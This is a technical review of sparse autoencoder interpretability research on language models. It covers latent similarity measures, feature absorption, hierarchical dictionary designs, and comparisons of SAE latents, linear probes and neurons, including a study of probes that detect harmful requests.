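$$\text{activation similarity}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_jf_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]\,\mathbb{E}[f_k^2]}}$$

$$\text{causal similarity}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert e_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert e_k\rVert^2}}$$

Decoder similarity compares the directions that latents add to the model's activations, activation similarity compares when and how strongly the latents fire, and causal similarity compares their effects on the output.

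Decoder similarity and activation similarity can disagree completely, because latents can reconstruct activations well without a fixed relationship between the direction each one writes and the inputs on which it fires. Suppose all activation vectors point the same way and differ only in length. One latent could reconstruct those of length 2 or less and another the longer ones. They write the same direction but never fire together, so their decoder similarity is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. Suppose instead that every vector is an equal mix of two perpendicular directions and each latent writes one of them. The latents always fire together at the same strength, so their decoder similarity is 0 and their activation similarity is 1.

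Causal similarity also depends on the rest of the model. If everything after the SAE's layer is linear, causal similarity equals the activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two directions' effects on the output. It therefore can't exceed the activation similarity, but it can be very different from the decoder similarity. For example, two directions 11 degrees apart have a decoder similarity of 0.98. If the later layers remove their shared component, only the small difference between them affects the output, and the two latents change it in opposite directions.

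A causal comparison can exaggerate the difference between two latents if it gives equal weight to effects that make no difference to the prediction. This seems to happen in the two one-layer models of Bricken and colleagues. Each model had a latent that fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores for all possible next tokens were negatively correlated. Both latents strongly raise the score of the full stop that comes next, and their effects differ on tokens that had almost no chance of following anyway. When the researchers instead weighted each latent's activation by its effect on the token that actually came next, they found that latents that fired together usually helped predict the same tokens.

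### Matching one latent with several

One-to-one matching has another problem, which is that a feature may have one latent in one dictionary and several in another. Suppose that four latents divide up the inputs of a fifth. They write the same direction as the original, and each accounts for a quarter of its *energy*, the average squared activation $m=\mathbb{E}[f_j^2]$. The activation similarity between the original and one part is

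$$\frac{m/4}{\sqrt{m\cdot m/4}}=\frac12 .$$

A one-to-one method pairs the original feature with one of its four parts and leaves the other three to be matched with other features. If the method requires an activation similarity of at least 0.7, it counts the original as unmatched, even though the four parts together reproduce its contribution exactly.

Suvorikova and colleagues avoid this by using *optimal transport*, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. They compare two dictionaries as follows:

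1. Give each latent a weight equal to its share of its dictionary's total energy.
2. Set the cost of moving weight between two latents at 2 × (1 − activation similarity), so it is 0 for identical activations and 2 for latents that never fire together.
3. Find the cheapest plan that moves all the weight of one dictionary onto the other and gives every latent there exactly its own weight. A latent's weight may go to several others. A small extra penalty discourages plans that concentrate the weight too much, which makes the answer unique.
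4. Read the total cost as the distance between the dictionaries, and the plan as a record of where each latent's weight went.

For the four-way split alone, the plan assigns a quarter of the original's weight to each part. In the simplest example of absorption, where the general latent doesn't activate on one-fifth of its cases, the plan assigns 80% of the weight to that latent and 20% to the latent that absorbed the rest. The shares may be less clear in a full dictionary, where the same weight can also go to other latents.

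Each move in the four-way split covers a distance of 1, half the maximum, so the total distance between the dictionaries is large even though no information is missing. Researchers have to look at the plan as well as the total to tell whether features were split or information was lost.

Suvorikova and colleagues applied the method to SAEs trained with different seeds on four language models. The smallest was TinyStories-1M, a model trained on simple children's stories. The average distance between its SAEs was 1.03 on stories about animals and 1.05 on stories about families. The extra penalty inflates both numbers, and even an SAE compared with itself has a distance above zero. But with 20 seeds, all 190 pairs of SAEs were further apart on family stories, so two SAEs can agree more on one subject than on another.

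The plan also shows that a match can be lopsided. A latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" in one SAE sent 98.75% of its weight to a latent for the same words in another, but that weight made up only 55% of the second latent's total. The second latent apparently represents everything the first one does and much else.

In the three larger models, TinyStories-33M, GPT-2 Small and Pythia 160M, the difference between topics was too small to distinguish from zero with ten seeds per model. Weak latents again accounted for much of the disagreement. The weakest latents, which together had 10% of the energy, accounted for 28% to 40% of the distance, while the strongest, which had half of the energy, accounted for 16% to 29%. This fits the finding that unstable latents are rarer and have less effect, though the researchers measured only activations here and didn't test whether matched latents change the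 output in the same way.

### When recovery is guaranteed

Dictionary learning doesn't always have several answers. In the theorem that Song and colleagues rely on, every activation vector is an exact combination of at most $k$ true features. Any SAE that reconstructs all the vectors then has to find the true features, apart from their order and scale, under three conditions:

- Two different combinations of up to $k$ features never add up to the same vector. This is the *spark condition*, and both the true and the learned dictionary have to satisfy it.
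- The data include enough different combinations.
- The SAE has as many latents as there are features, and never uses more than $k$ at once.

Latents for combinations of colour and shape violate the spark condition once two are active. "Blue square" plus "red circle" gives the same vector as "blue circle" plus "red square", because both sums contain the same two colours and the same two shapes.

The theorem's conditions call for a very large amount of varied data. With $m$ features, $k$ of them active at a time, it uses $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ suitable examples. That is 940,800 for the experiment with 16 features, three of them active at a time. For 16,384 features with 64 active, it is about $10^{363}$, far more than any training set could contain. But Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples in their experiment, and the TopK SAE still recovered the features almost perfectly, so recovery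 is possible even when the conditions for the guarantee aren't met.

Language-model activations also don't fit the assumption of exact reconstruction. The TopK SAEs for GPT-2 with 64 active latents left about 11% of the variance unexplained. When there are errors, it isn't enough for different combinations to give different vectors, because the vectors also have to be far enough apart. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) mentions low *coherence* as one condition that achieves this. Coherence, $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary, and the classical guarantee requires

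$$2k<1+\frac1\mu .$$

With 64 active latents, the guarantee requires $\mu$ to be below 1/127, or about 0.008. But any set of 16,384 directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions includes a pair with a similarity of at least 0.035, so the guarantee can't apply to a dictionary of that size, whatever the features are. Other guarantees allow more overlap on average but still rule out nearly parallel directions, and feature splitting produces latents that point in very similar directions.

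The encoder may be a further obstacle. Even when the true directions are known, it is difficult to work out which of them are present. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that an SAE's encoder, which adds only a simple selection step to a linear map, isn't powerful enough to find the solutions the theory describes. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a number of dimensions nearly proportional to the square of the number of active features to read back every combination. More powerful methods, which search for the sparsest explanation of each vector, need a number roughly proportional to the number of active features.

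As Dorrell notes in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, much of the older theory assumes that a particular process generates the data, and nobody knows whether language models represent text in that way. Peng and colleagues assume a single set of true features and predict that SAEs trained on different collections of text will share the features that are frequent in both. Frequently active latents are more consistent across runs, which fits this prediction but isn't strong support for it, because those latents also get more training. Paulo and Belrose also found many unshared latents that fired often.

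### Equally good solutions or imperfect training

Two SAEs may learn different features because several dictionaries are equally good, or because training stops before it reaches the best one. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference to the loss function's many local optima, which are solutions that no small change can improve. Either explanation could still hold, since these optima could be equally good or some could be much worse than others. If training fails to find the best dictionary, better training should lead the SAEs to learn the same features. If several dictionaries are equally good, researchers need another reason to prefer one.

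When a feature is continuous, two runs can learn different latents and have exactly the same loss. Suppose the data are spread evenly around a circle and eight latents cover it, with the nearest one active at each point. Another run could place all eight latents half a step further round without changing the loss. Each latent would then have a decoder similarity of 0.92 with its nearest counterparts in the other run, but an activation similarity of only about 0.5. Someone comparing only decoder directions would count the latents as the same, although the two runs divide the circle at different points.

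Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased agreement between runs. In experiments by Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable latents fell early in training but then levelled off, and it was still about 8% after 10 billion tokens. So too little training is unlikely to explain the remaining disagreement on its own, though the SAEs could still be stuck in poor local optima.

If separate runs find different features because training gets stuck short of the best solution, some runs might end up noticeably worse than others. In the TinyStories-1M experiments, the five SAEs were almost equally good, leaving between 14.25% and 14.67% of the variance unexplained. This favours the explanation that there are several equally good solutions, but it would also happen if every run got stuck at about the same level.

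Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of unstable latents, taken together, occupy much the same region of the activation space in every run, but each SAE seems to divide that region differently. They reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. TopK SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two suitable directions are enough to describe a plane, so an SAE can reconstruct those 20 features in many ways without finding any of them, and the loss doesn't favor the true features over these alternatives.

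GPT-2's unstable latents are a much less clear case. By the researchers' measure, they occupy 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, or roughly 450 to 500, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Two regions that each take up more than half of a space must overlap substantially, so this agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it would be for a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that other causes may produce some of the unstable latents.

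Researchers collected latents from many runs, built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones and trained it briefly. It reconstructed the activation vectors nearly as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so a dictionary doesn't need many unstable latents to do well. With further training, some of its latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which shouldn't have happened if the dictionary were already the best solution and ordinary training had merely failed to reach it. This suggests that the loss itself is partly responsible for the differences between runs, and that better optimisation alone wouldn't make every run agree.

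## Dictionaries that represent several levels at once

Since no single dictionary size captures both a general concept and its special cases well, several groups have changed how an SAE is trained or built so that one dictionary can represent both.

### Matryoshka SAEs

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after the Russian nesting dolls, is a dictionary with smaller dictionaries inside it. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and pick a series of sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots<m_r$, the last of which is the whole dictionary. Each training step then works as follows:

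1. The encoder computes the activations of all the latents once.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the first $m_1$ latents alone, then from the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary.
3. The loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\Big\lVert x-b^{\text{dec}}-\sum_{j=1}^{m_i} f_j(x)\,d_j\Big\rVert^2 .$$

An extra term, left out here, revives latents that have stopped firing. In experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers made the SAE sparse with *BatchTopK*, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others.

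The first step protects against absorption because a latent has only one activation per input, so it can't be active for the small dictionary and inactive for the large one. In the earlier toy data, a parent feature is present on 25% of inputs and its child on 5%, always together with the parent. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the parent's latent and the large one contains both latents. If the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child is present, the small dictionary outputs nothing on those inputs, and its squared error there rises from 1 to 2. That adds 0.05 to the average loss. With a penalty on total activation and $\lambda=0.1$, absorption otherwise lowers the loss by only about 0.003, so it now increases the total loss.

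This works only if the parent's latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the child's. Two latents that first appear at the same dictionary size are used in exactly the same reconstructions, so training still favors absorption between them. For example, a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents and a last boundary at 32,768 does not prevent absorption among the latents in its second half. Bussmann and Nabeshima's group also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which would separate most pairs at least some of the time.

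The inner dictionaries are also narrow enough for feature hedging, which tilted the parent's direction 13 degrees towards the child in the toy example with one latent. The larger dictionary can correct the result when both features are present, but not when the parent is alone, because that would take a negative activation. Adding the two reconstruction errors gives

$$0.40\,\sin^2\varphi+0.05\,(1-\sin 2\varphi),$$

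which is smallest at 7 degrees. The nesting roughly halves the tilt but doesn't remove it.

Bussmann and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with a tree of features. In the ordinary SAE, the latents for parent features did not fire when their child features were present. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly, with small overlaps that could come from hedging. Bussmann and colleagues also found the same problem in ordinary SAEs for a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

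Two groups developed the design independently, according to an earlier post, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary BatchTopK SAEs. They reconstructed the activation vectors less well, though the post describes the two kinds of SAE as having similar effects on the language model's predictions.

Martin-Linares and Ling tried to improve Matryoshka SAEs by freezing the encoder directions of the 197 latents that survived their repeated selection and training new SAEs around them. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAEs showed less absorption, but their labels were much less accurate at the lowest L0 settings. The selection also depended on how many latents could be active, and few survived from round to round when that number was 80 or less. The 197 latents therefore look more like a useful starting point at some settings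 than a core that every dictionary shares.

### Penalizing similar latents

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, keep an ordinary dictionary and add a penalty. For each latent $i$, they look for the latent $j(i)$ whose decoder direction is most similar, and call the cosine similarity $\rho_i$, or zero if it is negative. They also compute $\lVert f_i\rVert$, the square root of the latent's summed squared activations over a batch. The penalty is

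$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\rho_i^2\left(\lVert f_i\rVert+\lVert f_{j(i)}\rVert\right).$$

In a batch of 100 inputs from the toy data, the part in brackets is $\sqrt{25}+\sqrt5\approx7.24$ with separate latents for parent and child, and $\sqrt{20}+\sqrt{10}\approx7.63$ with full absorption. It therefore penalizes full absorption more than separate latents, whereas a penalty on total activation favors full absorption. But partial absorption gives a lower value than either, such as 7.07 when the child's latent takes over one-third of the parent's content.

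The factor $\rho_i^2$ solves this problem. The separate latents write perpendicular directions, so their penalty is zero, while any absorption makes the directions overlap. In this example, the penalty on similar directions therefore makes separate latents the best solution. Jin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee for the part in brackets holds only when the child's latent has taken over more than a threshold share of the parent's content. That threshold is about 10% for the median pair in their SAEs. They found that 88.1% of absorbing pairs met the condition, so the penalty pushes those pairs towards less absorption but may not eliminate it.

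OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalizes similar decoder directions regardless of activations. Jin and colleagues compared both methods with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each dictionary had 65,536 latents, with about 100 active at a time. The results are averages over five seeds, with 95% confidence intervals for absorption.

| SAE type | Absorption | Main latents per letter | Similarity to nearest latent | Prediction score |
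|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.9621 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 | 0.19 | 0.9597 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 | 0.10 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.9628 |

The prediction score has the same endpoints as recovered loss, but it measures how much the language model's predictions change.

Matryoshka has clearly lower absorption than C²R in this experiment, although Jin and colleagues write that C²R has the best. Matryoshka's absorption was also lower on Llama 3 8B, at 0.035 against 0.041. C²R had the lowest absorption on Qwen3 8B, where even the BatchTopK SAE scored only 0.007. Jin and colleagues argue that Matryoshka SAEs' low absorption comes with worse reconstruction. It does, but the difference is small by the prediction score: a Matryoshka SAE disturbs the model's predictions about 6% more than a BatchTopK SAE does, and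 C²R about 2% less.

The differences in splitting are too small to mean much. A score of 1.10 corresponds to 28.5 main latents for the 26 letters, and 1.04 to 27. The measure also misses splits into many small parts. The similarity column is weak evidence too, because OrtSAE and C²R both penalize similarity directly during training.

C²R could also do harm where the network's features have similar directions. If the directions for "labrador" and "poodle" are close together, a penalty on similarity pushes their latents away from the directions they should capture. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress features that are similar but distinct.

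### Giving each latent a parent

A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents but doesn't specify which are special cases of others. Researchers have to infer this afterwards, usually by checking whether one latent fires only when another does. Cao and colleagues show that this test can give badly wrong results. One latent in their GPT-2 dictionary has no discernible meaning but fires on 20% of tokens, so many unrelated latents appear to be special cases of it.

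Their *Tree SAE* builds the relations into the network. It arranges the latents in layers and gives each one either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A latent with a parent can fire only if the parent does. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the loss adds up the reconstruction errors from the first layer, the first two layers, and so on, so that parents have to be useful without their children.

Under this rigid arrangement, a child whose parent rarely fires gets little training. Every few thousand steps, the method reassigns latents that have not fired for 10 million tokens. It gives more children to parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly. In one test, the share of dead latents was close to zero in every layer with reassignment, compared with 8% in one layer without it. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents as a limitation.

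Two-layer and four-layer trees trained on GPT-2 Small, with 24,576 latents and an L0 between 32 and 80, showed much less splitting and absorption than TopK SAEs and about as much as Matryoshka SAEs. Reconstruction was better than with either.

A low absorption score is less surprising for this design than for the others. If the latent for "short" is a child of the latent for S, it can't fire while the S latent is inactive. But the rule requires only that the parent's activation be above zero, so a parent that barely fires would satisfy it, and an absorption score that counts only inactive parents would not detect this. The loss therefore has to make the parent represent its share of the content.

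The rule also excludes relations that real latents seem to have. If the latent for "home" and its translations were a child of the H latent, either it would have to stop firing on "zuhause" or the H latent would have to fire there by mistake.

### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes the encoder instead of the loss. An ordinary encoder computes all latent activations at once. The paper's encoder uses *matching pursuit*, an older algorithm that picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left. After subtracting a general feature, it can search the remainder for the specific one.

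The matching-pursuit SAE was tested on artificial data in which features at different levels of a hierarchy have perpendicular directions, while features at the same level may overlap. It reproduced both patterns, and the other types, including Matryoshka SAEs, did not. It also found features in image and image-text models that a single linear step can't detect.

Matching pursuit doesn't seem to prevent absorption in language models. Cao and colleagues found that matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed GPT-2's activations best but had more splitting and absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. The toy example suggests why. Suppose parent and child are both present with strength 1, and the dictionary includes a latent for their combination. That latent matches the vector with a value of √2, while the parent's and the child's own latents each match it with a value of 1. The algorithm therefore picks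 the combination first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct. Choosing latents one at a time doesn't favor general latents when a more specific one fits better.

### Latents with several parents

A tree allows each concept only one parent, but a poodle is both a dog and a pet, and a latent for appeals by defendants could belong under law and under people. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, let a latent have any number of parents, including none. Their method, AG-SAE, starts with a trained dictionary and repeats four steps:

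1. For each latent, look for a set of parents that are usually all active when it is, and whose combined output resembles its own. The set has to beat smaller and alternative sets, and the child has to improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve.
2. Train the dictionary further, with an added loss that strengthens the chosen relations.
3. Move any content that a child shares with its parents back to the parents, and add new latents where the reconstruction keeps failing.
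4. Choose all the parents again.

The third step can undo absorption without changing the reconstruction. If the child's latent writes the sum of the parent and child directions, the method raises the parent's activation by 1 and has the child's latent write only the child's direction. But the first step looks for parents that are active at the same time as the child. If a child had completely absorbed its parent, the two would not be active together, so the method may miss the worst cases.

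Shen and colleagues applied the third step's correction once to a finished SAE. One measure of absorption fell from 42.1% to 28.1%, and the variance explained changed by less than 0.01 percentage points. Since nothing else about the SAE changed, this is good evidence that the correction itself reduced absorption.

In the final dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the 30,718 active latents had neither parents nor children. Of the 7,091 with parents, 23.6% had more than one. These numbers depend on the thresholds for accepting a parent, but a tree would probably leave out many relations.

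The paper's main example is a child latent for references to appellants. Its three parent latents are for appellate expressions, forms of "appeal" and "appellant", and the parties in a lawsuit. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and on only six other tokens. The child is therefore close to the overlap of its parents, as a blue square is the overlap of blue and square. The parents alone accounted for 55% of the child's output on new text. The child may be a specific feature in its own right, or it may be a case of feature composition.

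### Found in the network or built into the dictionary

A lower absorption score could mean that a dictionary has found a hierarchy in the network, or only that its designers built one into the dictionary. In C²R, the score fell from 0.193 to 0.043 as Jin and colleagues raised the strength of their penalty from 0.1 to 10. They chose 5 because reconstruction got worse at 10, so the setting is a compromise between absorption and reconstruction, and nothing in the network shows that it is correct.

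However, these dictionaries are trained without first-letter labels. When a Matryoshka SAE's S latent fires on more of the words that start with S, it agrees better with a separately trained probe. This agreement supports the general latent, but it doesn't show that the network treats "short" as a special case of S, because that is a claim about how two latents are related.

Shen and colleagues used fresh text to test whether each such relation held and whether the child still improved the reconstruction. They also asked a language model to judge from the labels whether the child was a special case of its parents, without telling it which method had produced the relation. *HSAE* in the table is another design that allows only one parent.

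| SAE type | Variance explained | Absorption | Relations passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Matryoshka | 68.0% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| HSAE | 66.5% | 10.2% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 66.3% | 5.1% | 18.8% |
| AG-SAE | 67.0% | 9.2% | 69.6% |

Tree SAE had the least absorption but also the least reliable relations, so low absorption is little evidence that a dictionary's relations are reliable. Shen and colleagues think its lower L0, about 41 instead of 50, improved its absorption score. That seems doubtful, because Chanin's group found more absorption at lower L0.

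The ordinary SAE beat two designs made for hierarchies, partly because Shen and colleagues searched for its relations across the same wide range of possible structures as they did for AG-SAE. For the Matryoshka SAE, they linked latents by a simpler measure of how their activations correlate. The ranking therefore reflects the search methods as well as the dictionaries. The first two tests also resemble the criteria that AG-SAE uses to choose parents. The judge's verdicts are more independent of those criteria, and they show a smaller gap between AG-SAE and the ordinary SAE. For latents with one parent, the judge accepted 76.9% of AG-SAE's relations and 69.1% of the ordinary SAE's, but only 23.3% of Tree SAE's.

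Cao and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about their own design. For each child latent, they trained a probe to detect the tokens on which it fired, and accepted a relation if the parent and child were both among the five latents closest to the probe's direction. By this test, Tree SAEs on GPT-2 contained more valid relations than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs. But Cao's group had designed the loss to produce this kind of alignment, and the test can accept the wrong parent. For the "Monday" latent, a latent for number prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" was closer to the probe's direction than the actual parent was. Each group's method does better on tests that resemble its own training, and an independent judge preferred AG-SAE.

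Researchers can check learned hierarchies more reliably on artificial data, where they know the true hierarchy. Shen and colleagues built 24 features: eight with no parent, eight with one parent and eight with two. AG-SAE found every set of parents. Tree SAE and HSAE each found the parent for only two of the eight single-parent features and, as expected, found none of the pairs of parents.

Surprisingly, the ordinary SAE recovered all 24 features in this experiment and reconstructed the data perfectly, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered 19 and Tree SAE only 10. The ordinary SAE in the toy experiment by Bussmann and Nabeshima's group had shown clear absorption. The results may differ because Shen's ordinary SAE used BatchTopK and may have had enough active latents for every feature present, so merging features would bring no benefit. If so, the right L0 may help an SAE recover a hierarchy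 as much as a special design does, and a design that doesn't fit the data can make recovery worse.

In AG-SAE's graph, the number of latents with parents grew from 3,125 before any refinement to 7,091 after five rounds of training that rewarded parent-child relations. Absorption may have hidden the extra relations before the training, or the training may have created them. The share of these latents with several parents fell only slightly, from 25.0% to 23.6%, so the training probably isn't what made multiple parents common.

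Evidence that the hierarchies matter causally is thin. Shen and colleagues took the best latent for each first letter and either added its direction or ablated it, on 416 prompts. With AG-SAE, ablation had a 21% larger effect on the model's scores than with an ordinary SAE, and addition had a 14% larger one. Both effects were larger for 21 of the 26 letters. This shows that AG-SAE has stronger letter latents than an ordinary SAE, but Shen and colleagues didn't make the same comparison with Matryoshka or Tree SAEs. The experiment also didn't test the relations between parent and child latents. Researchers could test those by changing a parent's contribution and checking whether the model's behaviour shifts in the same way for all its children, while the differences between the children remain.

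Researchers also still have to choose the number of levels in most of these designs. Jin and colleagues gave their Matryoshka SAEs five nested sizes, and Cao and colleagues compared trees with two layers and with four. Drawing the sizes at random avoids fixed boundaries but requires choosing a distribution. AG-SAE has no preset depth, and its longest chain had nine levels, but its thresholds determine which links count and therefore how long a chain can get.

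## How well neurons, dictionary features and probes predict and control behaviour

A unit doesn't have to be canonical to be useful. A latent that misses some cases, or that another training run would divide differently, may still help a researcher detect harmful requests or remove an unwanted behaviour. Researchers can compare neurons, latents and probes by how well they do such jobs, using three measures that don't always agree:

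- *Prediction* is how accurately a description identifies a property in new inputs.
- *Reconstruction* is how much of the network's computation remains when the described units replace the original activations.
- *Control* is whether changing those units changes the intended behaviour and nothing else.

A short, readable label tends to lose on all three to a longer description. Suppose that harmful requests raise the activation of each of 20 latents by one standard deviation on average, and that the latents vary independently along bell curves. One latent alone then separates harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.76, where 0.5 is chance. The sum of $n$ latents has an AUROC of

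$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n/2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. That gives 0.94 for five latents and more than 0.999 for all 20. Nobody could sum up 20 latents in a few words. But someone who keeps only the most readable one loses accuracy, can't rebuild what the others contribute to the activation vector, and leaves them in place when ablating it.

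### Latents against linear probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They took the last token's activation vector from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. For the SAE version, they trained a linear classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The baselines were a linear probe on the whole vector and four other standard methods.

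To avoid choosing a winner after seeing the results, the researchers compared several methods on validation data for each task, then applied the one with the best score to test data. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than without the SAE option. SAE probes also gave no average improvement with scarce data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe.

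Other studies have reported good results for classifiers built on latents. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, the two sets of results need not conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine information across tokens, which latents they select and which baselines they use. Kantamneni's group found that the apparent advantage of SAEs that could combine tokens shrank once the ordinary probe could combine them too. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the group describes repeatedly finding promising results for SAEs that disappeared when compared with a stronger baseline.

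In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth, detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Some requests contained *jailbreaks*, text that tries to get around a model's safety training. The team trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They expected a probe restricted to a few latents to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so do better on the new examples.

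The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new examples, and the best single latents did worse. Probes using five or more latents closed most of the gap. They were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their performance fell more than the linear probe's on new data. Further training the SAEs on chat conversations helped but did not close the gap.

Part of the problem was that the dictionary had lost information. When the researchers trained a full linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original vector, its AUROC fell by 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on the new examples. This probe could use every direction in the reconstruction, so the restriction to a few latents can't explain the drop. After this project and similar negative results from other groups, the DeepMind team gave basic SAE research a lower priority.

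Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, not whether SAEs decompose activations well. He said that even with a perfect dictionary, sparse probes might not generalise better than ordinary ones. He thought a fairer test would let people use the labels to decide which latents a classifier may rely on.

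One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but a large one suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts. The team also conceded that it was now less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. Marks's objection seems right about the sparse probes, but it is weaker against the probe trained on the reconstruction, because a complete dictionary would have kept the information this probe lacked.

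Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to the test Marks proposed, on three tasks where SAE probes generalised badly. A language model ranked eight latents by how relevant their labels were to the task. For a task about the phrase "living room", it ranked a latent for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another, but all eight seemed necessary on the third. Labels can apparently help remove misleading latents, though three tasks are too few to show how often.

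The same gap between probes and single latents appears outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) reports that a linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of a particle with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the validation tests for that property. The probe used a whole vector, so the dictionary may still hold the information across several latents.

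### Neurons as units for tracing computation

Probes read out a property without explaining how the network computes it. To explain the computation, researchers look for a *circuit*, a small set of units that together produce a behaviour. Most recent work has built circuits from dictionary latents, on the assumption that neurons are too polysemantic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on Llama 3.1 8B.

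Their main task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". Let $m$ be the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of $m$ remained:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit only})-m(\text{all units averaged})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{all units averaged})}.$$

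A perfect circuit scores 1. Another test replaces the activations of the circuit's units with their averages and leaves the rest of the model alone. The score should then fall to 0 if the circuit includes everything that matters.

A transformer's MLP layers apply a nonlinear function to each coordinate of a long vector, then mix the results into a shorter output vector. Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the coordinates before the mixing, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. This fits the idea that features line up with individual coordinates only where a nonlinear function acts on each one.

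SAE latents gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did until the researchers changed how they estimated each unit's importance. With the better method, a circuit of about 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons got near-perfect scores on both tests, as good as circuits of SAE latents. In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate steps, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

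Neurons in a sparse circuit can still be polysemantic. A neuron could respond to plural subjects, Korean and HTTP requests, but in a set of short English sentences about secretaries and cars, it would respond only to the plural subjects. The 200 neurons account compactly for this behaviour, but they could need different labels in another task.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with *transcoders*, dictionaries that learn to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. Many transcoder latents were close copies of neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that both matched the same neuron. In late layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, these copies accounted for 58% of all latent activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They were much less common in early layers.

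The researchers then kept only the most active neurons on each token, about 50, and passed the layer's output through a trained linear map. This disturbed the language model's predictions less than transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the layer's output much less accurately. Some of what a transcoder reconstructs therefore seems to make little difference to the predictions. But the comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the researchers trained the linear map partly to keep the predictions the same, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct. When the researchers traced circuits with both, Gemma Scope transcoders reproduced the model's behaviour better than neurons did at practical circuit sizes, but TopK transcoders did not.

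In all eight comparisons on the 113 tasks from Kantamneni's study, classifiers using a few neurons did at least as well as those using a few transcoder latents. Transcoder latents did better on two-word phrases. Across 1,500 phrases, the best neuron for each phrase had an average AUROC of 0.988, but almost none of these neurons fired most strongly on the phrase itself. The best transcoder latent did so for 75.6% of the phrases.

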